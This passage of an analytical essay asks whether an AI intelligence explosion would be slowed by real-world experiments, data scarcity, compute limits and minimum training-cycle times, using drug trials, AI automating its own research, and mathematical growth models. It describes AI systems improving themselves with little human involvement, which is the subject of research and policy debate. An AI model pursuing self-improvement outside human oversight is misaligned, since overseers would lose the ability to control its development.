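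Some of the system's predictions were wrong. It predicted that the amino acid lysine would make yeast more vulnerable to high levels of sugar, but lysine protected the yeast. More knowledge might have led to a better prediction, but growing the yeast for a day was enough to correct this one. People still prepared solutions, carried some plates between machines and checked that the plans were safe.

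A fast laboratory is useful only if it interprets its results correctly. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, asks whether people can trust laboratories that work around the clock. An earlier system, A-Lab, is a good reason for caution. In 2023 its builders at Berkeley reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

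Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the results and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought the software had often misread the X-ray patterns, and that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. A-Lab's builders replied that they had aimed to show that a machine could make predicted compounds, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better.

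### Rounds and trials

Six ten-day rounds take 60 days whether each round includes a hundred tests or a million, provided the laboratory has the capacity to run them. Adding tests to each round shortens a project only if it reduces the number of rounds.

Sometimes it does. Suppose an enzyme stops working at some temperature between 0 and 100 °C, and a chemist wants to know that temperature to within about a tenth of a degree. Each test shows whether the enzyme survives at one temperature. A round of k evenly spaced tests divides the remaining range into k + 1 parts and shows which part contains the answer. After r rounds, the original range has been narrowed by a factor of

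(k + 1)ʳ,

which has to be about 1,000. If each round takes ten days, the chemist has these choices:

| Rounds | Tests in each round | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 days |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 50 days |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 20 days |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 10 days |

One large batch works here because the chemist can list every useful test in advance. Most of the 1,023 tests are wasted because they are far from the answer, but the batch is ten times as fast as testing one temperature at a time.

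Mixtures are harder because 20 ingredients, each either present or absent, allow about a million combinations, and varying the amounts adds vastly more. If each ingredient had the same effect whatever else was in the tube, 21 accurate tests would be enough, one with none of the ingredients and one with each ingredient alone. In the Ginkgo project, however, the best amount of one ingredient depended on the others. In that case, the practical approach is to find a promising group of mixtures and test similar ones in the next round.

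Other experiments have to wait because they test something that an earlier experiment must discover first. Better planning can't remove that wait, but it might avoid some others. After seeing some results, GPT-5 suggested more than 20 ingredients that were not on its list. Staff bought those they could find, and several ended up in the best mixtures. An AI with better knowledge of chemistry might have asked for them at the start and saved a round or two.

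A later round of tests may also have to wait until an earlier round shows that it is safe to proceed. For example, a company can't give a new drug to 10,000 people before testing its safety in a much smaller group.

### From a molecule to a medicine

Even after AI speeds up a drug's design, years of testing can remain, as with rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says AI helped it get from choosing a target protein to choosing a molecule in about 18 months, ending in early 2021. Tests in animals and small trials in people followed. On 9 September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

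The whole process would then take about ten and a half years. Even if AI designed the molecule instantly, it would take about nine.

The preceding trial treated 71 patients for 12 weeks. Those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. That is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients and the margins of error overlapped. The trial was also too short to show whether patients would live longer.

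### Five ways to shorten the wait

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a fast thinker would keep working during waits like these. Besides finding the answer in existing data, it could look for quicker tests, run many rough tests in parallel, combine tests, build faster instruments, or choose a design that works whichever hypothesis is true. Medical researchers already use versions of all five.

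A quicker test usually measures a stand-in, such as lung capacity instead of survival. Some stand-ins are very good. For example, drugs that reduce the amount of HIV in the blood also prevent illness, so researchers can learn a lot about a new HIV drug in weeks instead of waiting to see whether patients fall ill.

Other stand-in measures are dangerously misleading. Doctors knew that people with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and had drugs to suppress those beats. In a trial reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on two of these drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebos. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but also killed patients. An AI that understood the heart better might have foreseen this, but one that chose drugs for their effect on heartbeats would have favoured the harmful ones. To check a new stand-in measure against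 the slow outcome, researchers have to wait for that outcome.

Running many rough tests reduces random errors but not errors that the tests share. If each test has a random error of typical size s and all of them have the same hidden bias b, the typical error in the average of n tests is

√(b² + s²/n).

With s = 10 and b = 3, one test has a typical error of 10.4. A hundred tests reduce it to 3.2, but a million can't reduce it below 3. Tests on mice share a bias of this kind, because mice differ from people. Human cells grown in a dish avoid that problem but leave out the rest of the body.

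Larger trials in people can give answers sooner. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine in late July 2020 and eventually enrolled about 43,500 volunteers. By November, 162 people in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group had caught the disease, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 11 December. With a tenth as many volunteers, the same number of infections would have taken far longer to appear. But half of the volunteers had been followed for less than about two months after their second dose, so the trial couldn't show how long protection would last, and adding volunteers would not have changed that.

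Ageing is an extreme case. After early adulthood, a person's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Suppose a drug slows ageing by 10 percent from the age of 50. After t years, the person's body has aged 0.9t years, so the risk of dying is

2^(−0.1t/8)

times what it would otherwise have been. This is less than 1 percent lower after one year, about 8 percent lower after ten and 16 percent lower after 20. For a trial with two equal groups, detecting such a difference takes roughly

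31 ÷ (ln h)²

deaths, where h is the average death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. Over 20 years, this comes to about 2,600 deaths, so a trial of around 14,000 people could be enough. In a single year it would take about 1.7 million deaths. If 0.4 percent of 50-year-olds die each year, the trial would need over 400 million of them, several times as many as there are in the world.

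A quick measure of ageing would avoid this, and researchers have built several from chemical marks on DNA. Old blood samples can show whether these marks predict death, but not whether a new drug that changes the marks also delays death, because the people who gave the samples never took the drug.

Side effects can be hard to detect because they are rare or because they appear late. If a drug harms one person in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case, but they can all be tested at the same time. Adding people does not shorten the wait for delayed harm. Doctors gave the hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women for some 30 years before researchers linked it in 1971 to a rare cancer in their daughters, who were mostly in their teens or early twenties. Even a bigger trial in the 1940s could not have revealed these cancers until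 the daughters grew up.

Testing several treatments in one trial can reduce the number of rounds needed. In the 1980s a trial called ISIS-2 gave 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks either aspirin, a clot-dissolving drug, both or neither. Over five weeks, aspirin reduced deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease by 23 percent, the clot-dissolving drug by 25 percent and the two together by 42 percent. That is what one would expect if they worked independently, since 0.77 × 0.75 ≈ 0.58. One trial replaced two or three, but it still took five weeks to see each patient's result. The method is also limited because nobody can safely take a hundred experimental drugs at once.

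Faster instruments help most before a trial starts. The supplement gives the hypothetical example of ordering a single bacterium that carries the genes to make every drug the AI wants to test, and another that takes instructions by radio. Bacteria like these could save weeks of ordering and mixing. They wouldn't make a scarred lung heal sooner, but more frequent measurements could reveal a large or dangerous effect earlier.

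The supplement uses the satellite navigation system GPS as its example of a design that works under every hypothesis. According to the supplement, the satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In fact, an early test satellite had one clock with a correction that engineers could switch on. They left it off for about 20 days in 1977, found that the clock drifted almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicted, and switched it on. With either design, they could launch before everyone accepted the theory.

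Similarly, a doctor can give an antibiotic that kills many kinds of bacteria before the laboratory has identified the one responsible. In 2020 companies manufactured several Covid-19 vaccines before they knew which would work, and accepted that they might have to throw some away. This saved months of production time, but it didn't replace the trials. Acting on several hypotheses at once also fails when they call for opposite actions, as when a drug might either cure or kill.

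### Reading the human genome

The supplement's best historical case is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget.

Finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is a small saving, but the project's pace changed a great deal along the way. It mapped most of the genome in about 15 months around 1999 and 2000, then spent its last years filling gaps and checking. The supplement places this burst in the final two years and credits improved methods and equipment. The earlier date supports its argument just as well, because researchers had still noticed what was slow and found ways to speed it up. In 2022, using later machines, a team at Stanford University read a patient's genome in just over five hours, about 20,000 times faster than the original project.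 The comparison is a little unfair, since the team could line up its fragments against the genome that the project had already assembled.

DNA was unusually well suited to this. Laboratories can read different stretches at the same time, the chemistry that identifies each letter is quick, and no step involved waiting years for an outcome, as a trial of an ageing drug would. Even so, the project left about 8 percent of the genome unread, mostly long repetitive stretches that its machines couldn't piece together. Researchers finished those in 2022, after engineers developed machines that could read much longer pieces of DNA.

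## Does AI research itself need the outside world?

AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers. They change how a model is built or trained, then test whether the new version is better. If an AI could do all of this by itself, it could improve for many generations inside a data centre before dealing with the outside world. Slow drug trials and monthly economic statistics would limit what it could achieve in medicine or economics, but not how quickly it got better at AI research. But if AI research depends on the outside world, every generation would have to wait for it. Much of the dispute over an intelligence explosion is about whether AI research can be done without the outside world.

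Some AI research clearly needs very little contact with the world. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change to a network's design helps. She trains two small models on the same text, one with the change and one without, and measures each model's loss on text that neither has seen. The loss is the average of

log₂(1/p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits on that token, and one that gives it 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit. The model with the lower average loss predicts better. The whole experiment takes only chips and recorded text.

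AI models are already better than people at some work of this kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model while still passing correctness checks. Claude made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. People chose the goal and the score in advance, so Claude only had to rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again.

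Research often has to wait for something, though:

- Computing time. A company has a limited number of chips, so more ideas mean a longer queue for experiments.
- Long training runs. Training a leading model takes weeks or months. Researchers try most ideas on small models first. A run that needs a thousandth of the computing of a 90-day run takes about two hours on the same chips, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.
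- Judgements of quality. Reed points out that on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.
- Skills that nobody has recorded. A research paper describes the experiments that worked, but rarely the months of decisions that led to them.

Waiting for a training run or a free chip requires no contact with the outside world, unless the company has to buy more chips. But people may have to judge quality and provide examples of skills that haven't been recorded.

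### Forethought's case

Forethought argues in a September 2026 essay that a lack of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but would not stop it from accelerating. A company can lack data in three ways. It may have too few examples of a familiar kind (quantity), examples that aren't good enough (quality), or no examples of a skill at all (coverage). For instance, a company with thousands of finished financial models in Excel may have no record of anybody building one.

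Forethought dates the start of the explosion from when AI reaches parity with human researchers, meaning a company would make about as much progress using only its AIs as using only its people. Forethought expects AIs at parity to be much faster and more numerous than people but worse at learning from few examples. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

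Forethought worries least about the quantity of data. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion assume researchers will keep getting the same ability from less computing and less data. If that trend drives the explosion, the explosion won't require an ever larger supply of text. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

Quality is a bigger problem, because companies now improve their data partly by paying for human skill. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that people can easily supply. To get past it, an AI has to produce better examples than any it has seen. One way is to have the AI think about a problem for a long time, then train the next version to reach the same answer quickly. People can also set problems they can't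 solve, provided somebody or something can check the answers. Progress above the ceiling depends heavily on such checks. AlphaZero went far beyond human play without human examples, but it could use the rules of chess to determine who had won.

Forethought adds that the data in many areas is already close to the ceiling. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, passing the ceiling may not make much difference.

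Coverage becomes a problem when an AI discovers something new. AI models have learned the transformer design well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. The AI can write a few papers about it, but a model that needs thousands of varied examples to learn an idea won't learn much from them. It may therefore become worse at research just after a breakthrough, until it has produced enough examples or found a way to learn from fewer. Forethought calls this setback the paradigm tax. A company could avoid it by keeping to familiar methods, but would then have to give up promising ideas.

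Forethought thinks it unlikely that these problems together would make the explosion take more than twice as long. In its example, an explosion without the data problems takes four months to get from human level to somewhat beyond it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With them, the two stages take six months and one and a half months. The total rises from five months to seven and a half, and the second stage still takes a quarter as long as the first.

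The example assumes its conclusion by multiplying both stages by 1.5. Above the ceiling, each generation has to make and check better data than the last, and checking may get harder as the work becomes more advanced. If the second stage were multiplied by six instead, both stages would last six months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought uses the same factor for both because no step above the ceiling can draw on human data, so each is harder by about the same amount. That is plausible, but nobody has measurements of AI research beyond human level to test it with.

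The estimate also covers only the time after parity. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay parity, because companies have plenty of data on coding but much less on research taste, the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth pursuing.

### Learning other jobs afterwards

After the explosion, AI would still have to learn most of the jobs in the economy. Forethought expects it to learn them with the efficient learning algorithm that automated researchers would have developed by then. It argues that learning algorithms carry over to new fields, even though trained skills usually don't, and cites AlphaZero, the transformer and the human brain as evidence. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, but people also use it to learn reading and abstract mathematics.

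Forethought says an AI company could do better than evolution because it could deliberately test whether a learning algorithm transfers to new kinds of tasks. The company would develop the algorithm on coding and mathematics, then try it on very different digital tasks, such as the game World of Warcraft, accounting software and government IT systems, and on a few real-world tasks. It would revise the algorithm wherever it failed.

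Reed draws the opposite lesson from evolution. It tested brains on a whole world of varied problems, and researchers in a data centre would have far fewer. Forethought's procedure partly addresses this objection, since success on many different kinds of task would be good evidence that an algorithm works broadly. But digital practice tasks tend to give quick results and let the learner start again, so an algorithm could do well on all of them and still fail at a job where mistakes take a year to show up.

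Forethought is also unsure whether training a model from scratch will ever need as little data as teaching a person. It is more confident in other routes, such as models that learn from what they have just read or done without changing their weights.

To supply the remaining data, Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would produce about 333 years of experience per job (1,000 × 4 ÷ 12), or about eight 40-year careers. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could learn a great deal from this. The recordings would catch different projects at different stages, but they could not follow any decision for longer than four months. They would therefore miss some of what a manager learns over ten years by seeing how her early decisions turned out.

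Getting permission to use companies' data could take longer than recording it. Forethought imagines a sandwich industry with three companies, each making $1 a year in profit. If all three sell their private data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, and the company that held out gets $4 of that. All three are better off if they all sell than if none do, but each does better still by holding out while the other two sell. Forethought thinks deals are likely anyway, perhaps with a separate AI for each company that shares its data. It guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

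### Skills that nobody wrote down

Reed told Transformer that the need for data would slow AI research itself. An AI company has to design experiments, coordinate dozens of research projects and run enormous computing clusters. Much of the knowledge this requires is in people's heads, and some depends on studies nobody has done yet.

Reed also considers what would happen if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera and narrated their work. He suspects that it would take months to collect enough data to begin, that the first attempt to use it would fail, and that such delays would add several years to the process. But his example is about chipmaking, and a software intelligence explosion by definition doesn't require new chips.

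Forethought has a good reply in the case of AI research, where the company that needs the data also produces it. The company can record its own researchers, study each failure and design exercises for whatever its AI does badly. Agents also keep records of their work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. That is 720,000 hours of work a day, or about 360 working years, so Anthropic collects more experience in a day than Forethought's 1,000 people would in four months. But these records show only what the agents did, and an AI can learn good judgement from them only if there is some way to tell which decisions were good.

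Building environments to train AI models often takes an expert. Peter McIntyre's company builds ones that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The work requires skilled red-teamers, people who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and McIntyre told Transformer that the supply of top red-teamers is limited. He also warned that building environments too quickly produces "slop". According to Reed, an engineer at Mechanize, another company that makes such environments, spends about a week correcting a single failure in a leading model.

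Transformer adds that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for today's training methods. If so, Forethought's head cameras would be of little use until someone finds a better way to train on the footage. McIntyre says the limits on his own work could change. His experience is strong evidence about how companies train models now, so it is most relevant to how soon AI reaches parity.

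In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel stresses how many examples AI training needs. He writes that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations. The model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Reinforcement learning can't simply replace the experts, because a model that never produces a right answer has nothing to learn from.

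Patel also argues that bigger models would not solve the problem. A standard formula for a model's loss is

E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. DeepMind's 2022 estimates were about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. With these values, when a company divides its computing between size and data in the best way, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last one. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so the last term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The amount of data could then shrink by a factor of

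1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten. He estimates that people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than AI models do, so even a model of unlimited size would leave most of the gap. The formula applies only to today's training methods, and humans are proof that more efficient learning is possible.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover a better way to learn, a problem people have worked on for most of a century. A commenter replied that they would only have to speed up the usual research. If the discovery is 5 to 15 years away at today's pace, research that goes five times faster would get there in one to three. This is a good answer, because inventors don't need the abilities they give their inventions. However, it assumes a large speed-up, which computing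 power may limit more than data does.

### More researchers, the same chips

In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays roughly fixed while the number of AI researchers grows. They can have far more ideas, but they all have to test them on the same computers. A common way to estimate the effect is

speed-up = (increase in research labour)^a,

where a is the share of progress that comes from labour and the rest comes from computing. What companies spend on each gives a rough idea of a. On estimates from 2025, about a third of research spending went on people and two-thirds on computing. Forethought's 2026 essay assumes that labour's share is about a half.

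| Increase in research labour | Speed-up if a = 1/3 | Speed-up if a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 32 |

Forethought suggests that at parity, people and AIs working together might supply ten times as much labour as people alone. Software would then improve about three times as fast. AI progress as a whole would be only about twice as fast, since part of it comes from adding chips.

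*AI 2027* (2025) gave larger figures. A commenter on Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) summarised them: AIs that could do all of the coding would make AI research about five times faster, and AIs that outdid the best human researchers would make it about 25 times faster. The commenter, who expects a rapid explosion, thought a threefold speed-up from the coders more likely than a fivefold one. The figure of 25 already allows for a severe shortage of computing. It assumes 200,000 copies, each working 40 times as fast as a person, which is equivalent to eight million people. That is 8,000 times the labour of a company that began with 1,000 researchers. With a = 1/3, the formula gives a speed-up of 20, so *AI 2027*'s figure was only slightly higher than the one implied by the spending estimates from 2025.

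The formula may overstate the speed-up, because it implies that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, yet even a million researchers could not test anything without a computer. If labour is a poor substitute for computing, the speed-up has a ceiling, much as extra code did little to raise the number of software releases on GitHub. The formula could also understate the speed-up, because it counts researchers but ignores how good they are. Better researchers might stop hopeless runs early or design smaller experiments that answer the same question.

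Interconnects doubts that AI companies would give automated researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of computing when it is so scarce. It also argues that AI research consists largely of examining data and following hunches. For example, the team that built the model Tülu 3 found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. Interconnects calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily raising a score. An AI that made many more attempts might make more such finds, but each attempt uses computing.

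Forethought takes a shortage of computing power more seriously than a shortage of data. Some improvements work better in larger training runs. If progress would be half as fast without ever larger runs, Forethought thinks that could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. AI research would then depend on the outside world, because it would need more chip factories and power stations.

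### The evidence of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether Claude-powered agents could carry out a research project from start to finish. The problem was how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was

(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

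If the floor were 60 percent and the ceiling 80, for instance, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, which is the weakness of relying on small, quick experiments.

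The agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings with one another. Their success is good evidence that AI can do useful research without a steady supply of outside data once someone has turned the goal into a score, but much weaker evidence that an AI could decide what to measure.

Most of Anthropic's research still involves people. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is the fourth step on a five-step scale from the research group Epoch AI. Claude had not reached the fifth step, full autonomy, in any area that Anthropic measured. The estimate can't show whether the research needs human judgement, because a person was supervising throughout. It also relies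 on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

It is less clear how much faster the research has become. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), of the AI testing organisation METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, if the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which the company considers somewhat too high. But in August, Anthropic did not believe its AI research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

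These figures can all be roughly right. If labour accounts for half of progress, doubling each researcher's output makes research only 1.4 times faster, and quadrupling it makes research twice as fast. Outsiders have little evidence with which to check the figures. METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about what the evidence meant.

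These figures don't show how much the research depended on new data from people. Forethought thinks a shortage of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. If so, progress can continue without an ever larger supply of human text. It may still depend on people for the quality and coverage of the data, though, because companies were paying experts to write tasks and sample answers for the new kind of training.

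People are still better than AI at deciding what to work on. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement in choosing goals, and says people still have an advantage in knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It also argues that these gaps may not hold AI back much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

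Anthropic found more progress with smaller decisions. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a next step based on what the researcher knew then. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so the scores are better for comparing models with one another than with people. Wrong turns like these also become clear by the end of the session, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research proposal was good, and nobody ever finds out for most rejected proposals.

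Training an AI to judge proposals would therefore take data that hardly exists yet. Even a test that asks models to pick the better of two proposals would need about 1,500 pairs to distinguish a model that is right 65 percent of the time from one that is right 60 percent of the time, by a rule of thumb that companies use to compare versions of a product. Experts could label the pairs, but experts are scarce and often disagree. An AI company could instead carry out both proposals in every pair and see which worked better, without any data from outside. If it could test ten proposals at a time and each took a week, all 3,000 would take almost six years. If two-hour tests on small models were good enough, all 3,000 would take 25 days.

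## How does a minimum loop time change an intelligence explosion?

Even if AI researchers can test ideas on small models in two hours, a company still has to train each full-size successor, which takes months. The usual equation for an intelligence explosion leaves this delay out. It treats improvement as continuous, so that every gain in ability immediately helps to produce the next one:

dA/dt = kA^r.

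Here A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is its growth rate, and k sets the overall pace. If r = 1, doubling the ability doubles the growth rate, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is more than 1, each takes less time, and the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. With r = 2, k = 1 and a starting ability of 1, ability is 2 at time 0.5, 4 at time 0.75 and 100 at time 0.99, and it exceeds any finite value before time 1. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at time 1, called a vertical asymptote.

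We might expect r to be below 1, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. But once AI does all the research, a more efficient AI also means more researchers on the same chips. Economists' models then give

r = 1 + λ − β,

where λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research labour and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half, and the equation reaches infinity after 19 months.

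The value of λ looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues warn could inflate the estimates. They also don't expect anything to reach infinity, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

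### Growth in steps

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replaces continuous growth with separate cycles. Suppose again that r = 2, but that each gain arrives only at the end of a cycle lasting one unit of time. If the gain is the square of the current ability, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This is much faster than exponential growth. But ability has only doubled by time 1, when the continuous version reaches infinity. With cycles, ability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

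Ability can pass every limit by a fixed date only if the cycles keep getting shorter. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive cycles, and let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the gains. Ord proves that ability grows without limit by a finite date if, and only if,

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … is infinite.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles end before any given date, so the total gain by that date is finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, ability can't pass that total, however many cycles there are. If the times add up to a finite total but the gains don't, infinitely many cycles end before a fixed date, and their combined gains exceed any level.

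If cycles shorten too slowly, ability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each cycle multiplies it. Suppose the cycles last 1 day, 1/2 day, 1/3 day and so on. The first million take only about 14 days, but the total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. If the nth cycle instead lasts 1/n^1.01 days, which is only slightly shorter, all the cycles together take about 101 days. Ability would then become infinite by the end of that time even if the cycles added only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

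Growth can also be faster than exponential without an asymptote even when improvement is continuous. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, ability (A) grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord notes that Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the technological singularity, preferred this form because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

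### Solomonoff's four years

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked out an early model of this kind. In a simplified version, computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the work of improving them. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

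Both conditions of the theorem hold, so computing speed exceeds every finite value before the end of year four. But the 20th generation of computers would have to follow the 19th within two minutes.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more detailed version, in which money buys AI computer scientists and the price of computing falls faster as the research community grows. If a year's spending would at first buy AI equal to a tenth of the human computer science community, his equations reach infinity in about 11 years. Ten times the spending shortens this to 4.6 years, and a tenth of the spending lengthens it to 21.5 years. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations stop being valid as they approach it, but he still thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years very likely. His equations include no delay for manufacturing the cheaper computers.

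Now suppose that some outside step, such as manufacturing, prevents any cycle from taking less than three months. The cycles last 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and then 3 months each from then on. This table shows computing speed as a multiple of its starting value, with a one-year minimum for comparison:

| Time | No minimum | Three-month minimum | One-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
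| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 years | No limit | 32 | 8 |
| 5 years | – | 512 | 16 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 | 32 |

The three-month minimum removes the asymptote, but speed still doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold annual increase. The original pace was one doubling every two years, so doublings come eight times as often. With the one-year minimum, they come only twice as often as they did originally.

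Whether sixteenfold growth a year, or one doubling every three months, counts as an explosion depends on what is growing. It would be extraordinary for computer hardware. But Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that better software already doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months, and doubling every three months would be only 1.5 times as fast.

### How much can one cycle achieve?

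A minimum generation time limits how often an AI can produce a successor, but not how much better the successor is. For software to improve ten times as fast as it does now, with one generation every three months, each generation would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the last.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models a case in which the gains do keep growing, but each improvement enlarges the AI workforce only after a fixed delay. With a three-month delay, the workforce at any moment depends on AI's ability three months earlier. That ability was finite, so the workforce can add only a finite amount over the next three months, and ability never reaches infinity. But with the estimates of λ and β above, the logarithm of ability eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that stage, a thousandfold improvement would become a millionfold one in 6.4 months,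 and a trillionfold one 6.4 months later.

Ord finds it plausible that each cycle would instead multiply ability by a constant factor. He describes four phases. Progress starts at a steady human pace, then accelerates as AI takes over the research and generation times fall. Once generation times stop falling, growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase. Finally, it levels off as the room for improvement runs out.

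Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how much research can be done in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing changes. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once, could let more engineers work usefully at the same time.

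According to Trammell, an explosion goes ahead as the usual models predict if these tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows. If the tools improve more slowly than the workforce grows, but still faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Nobody has good measurements of this. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see at what group size the extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work.

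The size of each gain also matters for regulation. A law requiring three months between models would rule out an asymptote, but it would still allow a model 100 times as efficient as the last. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, which would cover large jumps as well as frequent ones.

### Three loops and their delays

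Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which AI could speed up its own development. It could write better software, design better chips and manufacturing methods, or run the factories that make chips. Each has its own delay:

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Cause of the delay | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
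| Software | About 3 months | Training a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months | Adapting factories and printing new chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years | Building new factories | 80% | About a hundred-thousandfold on Earth |

The chances and the room for improvement are very rough guesses. Forethought is most confident about the slowest loop, in which robots build more robots and factories, because twice as many robots can build twice as many more, which keeps growth going. Software isn't guaranteed to keep improving this way because the next improvement may be much harder to find than the last.

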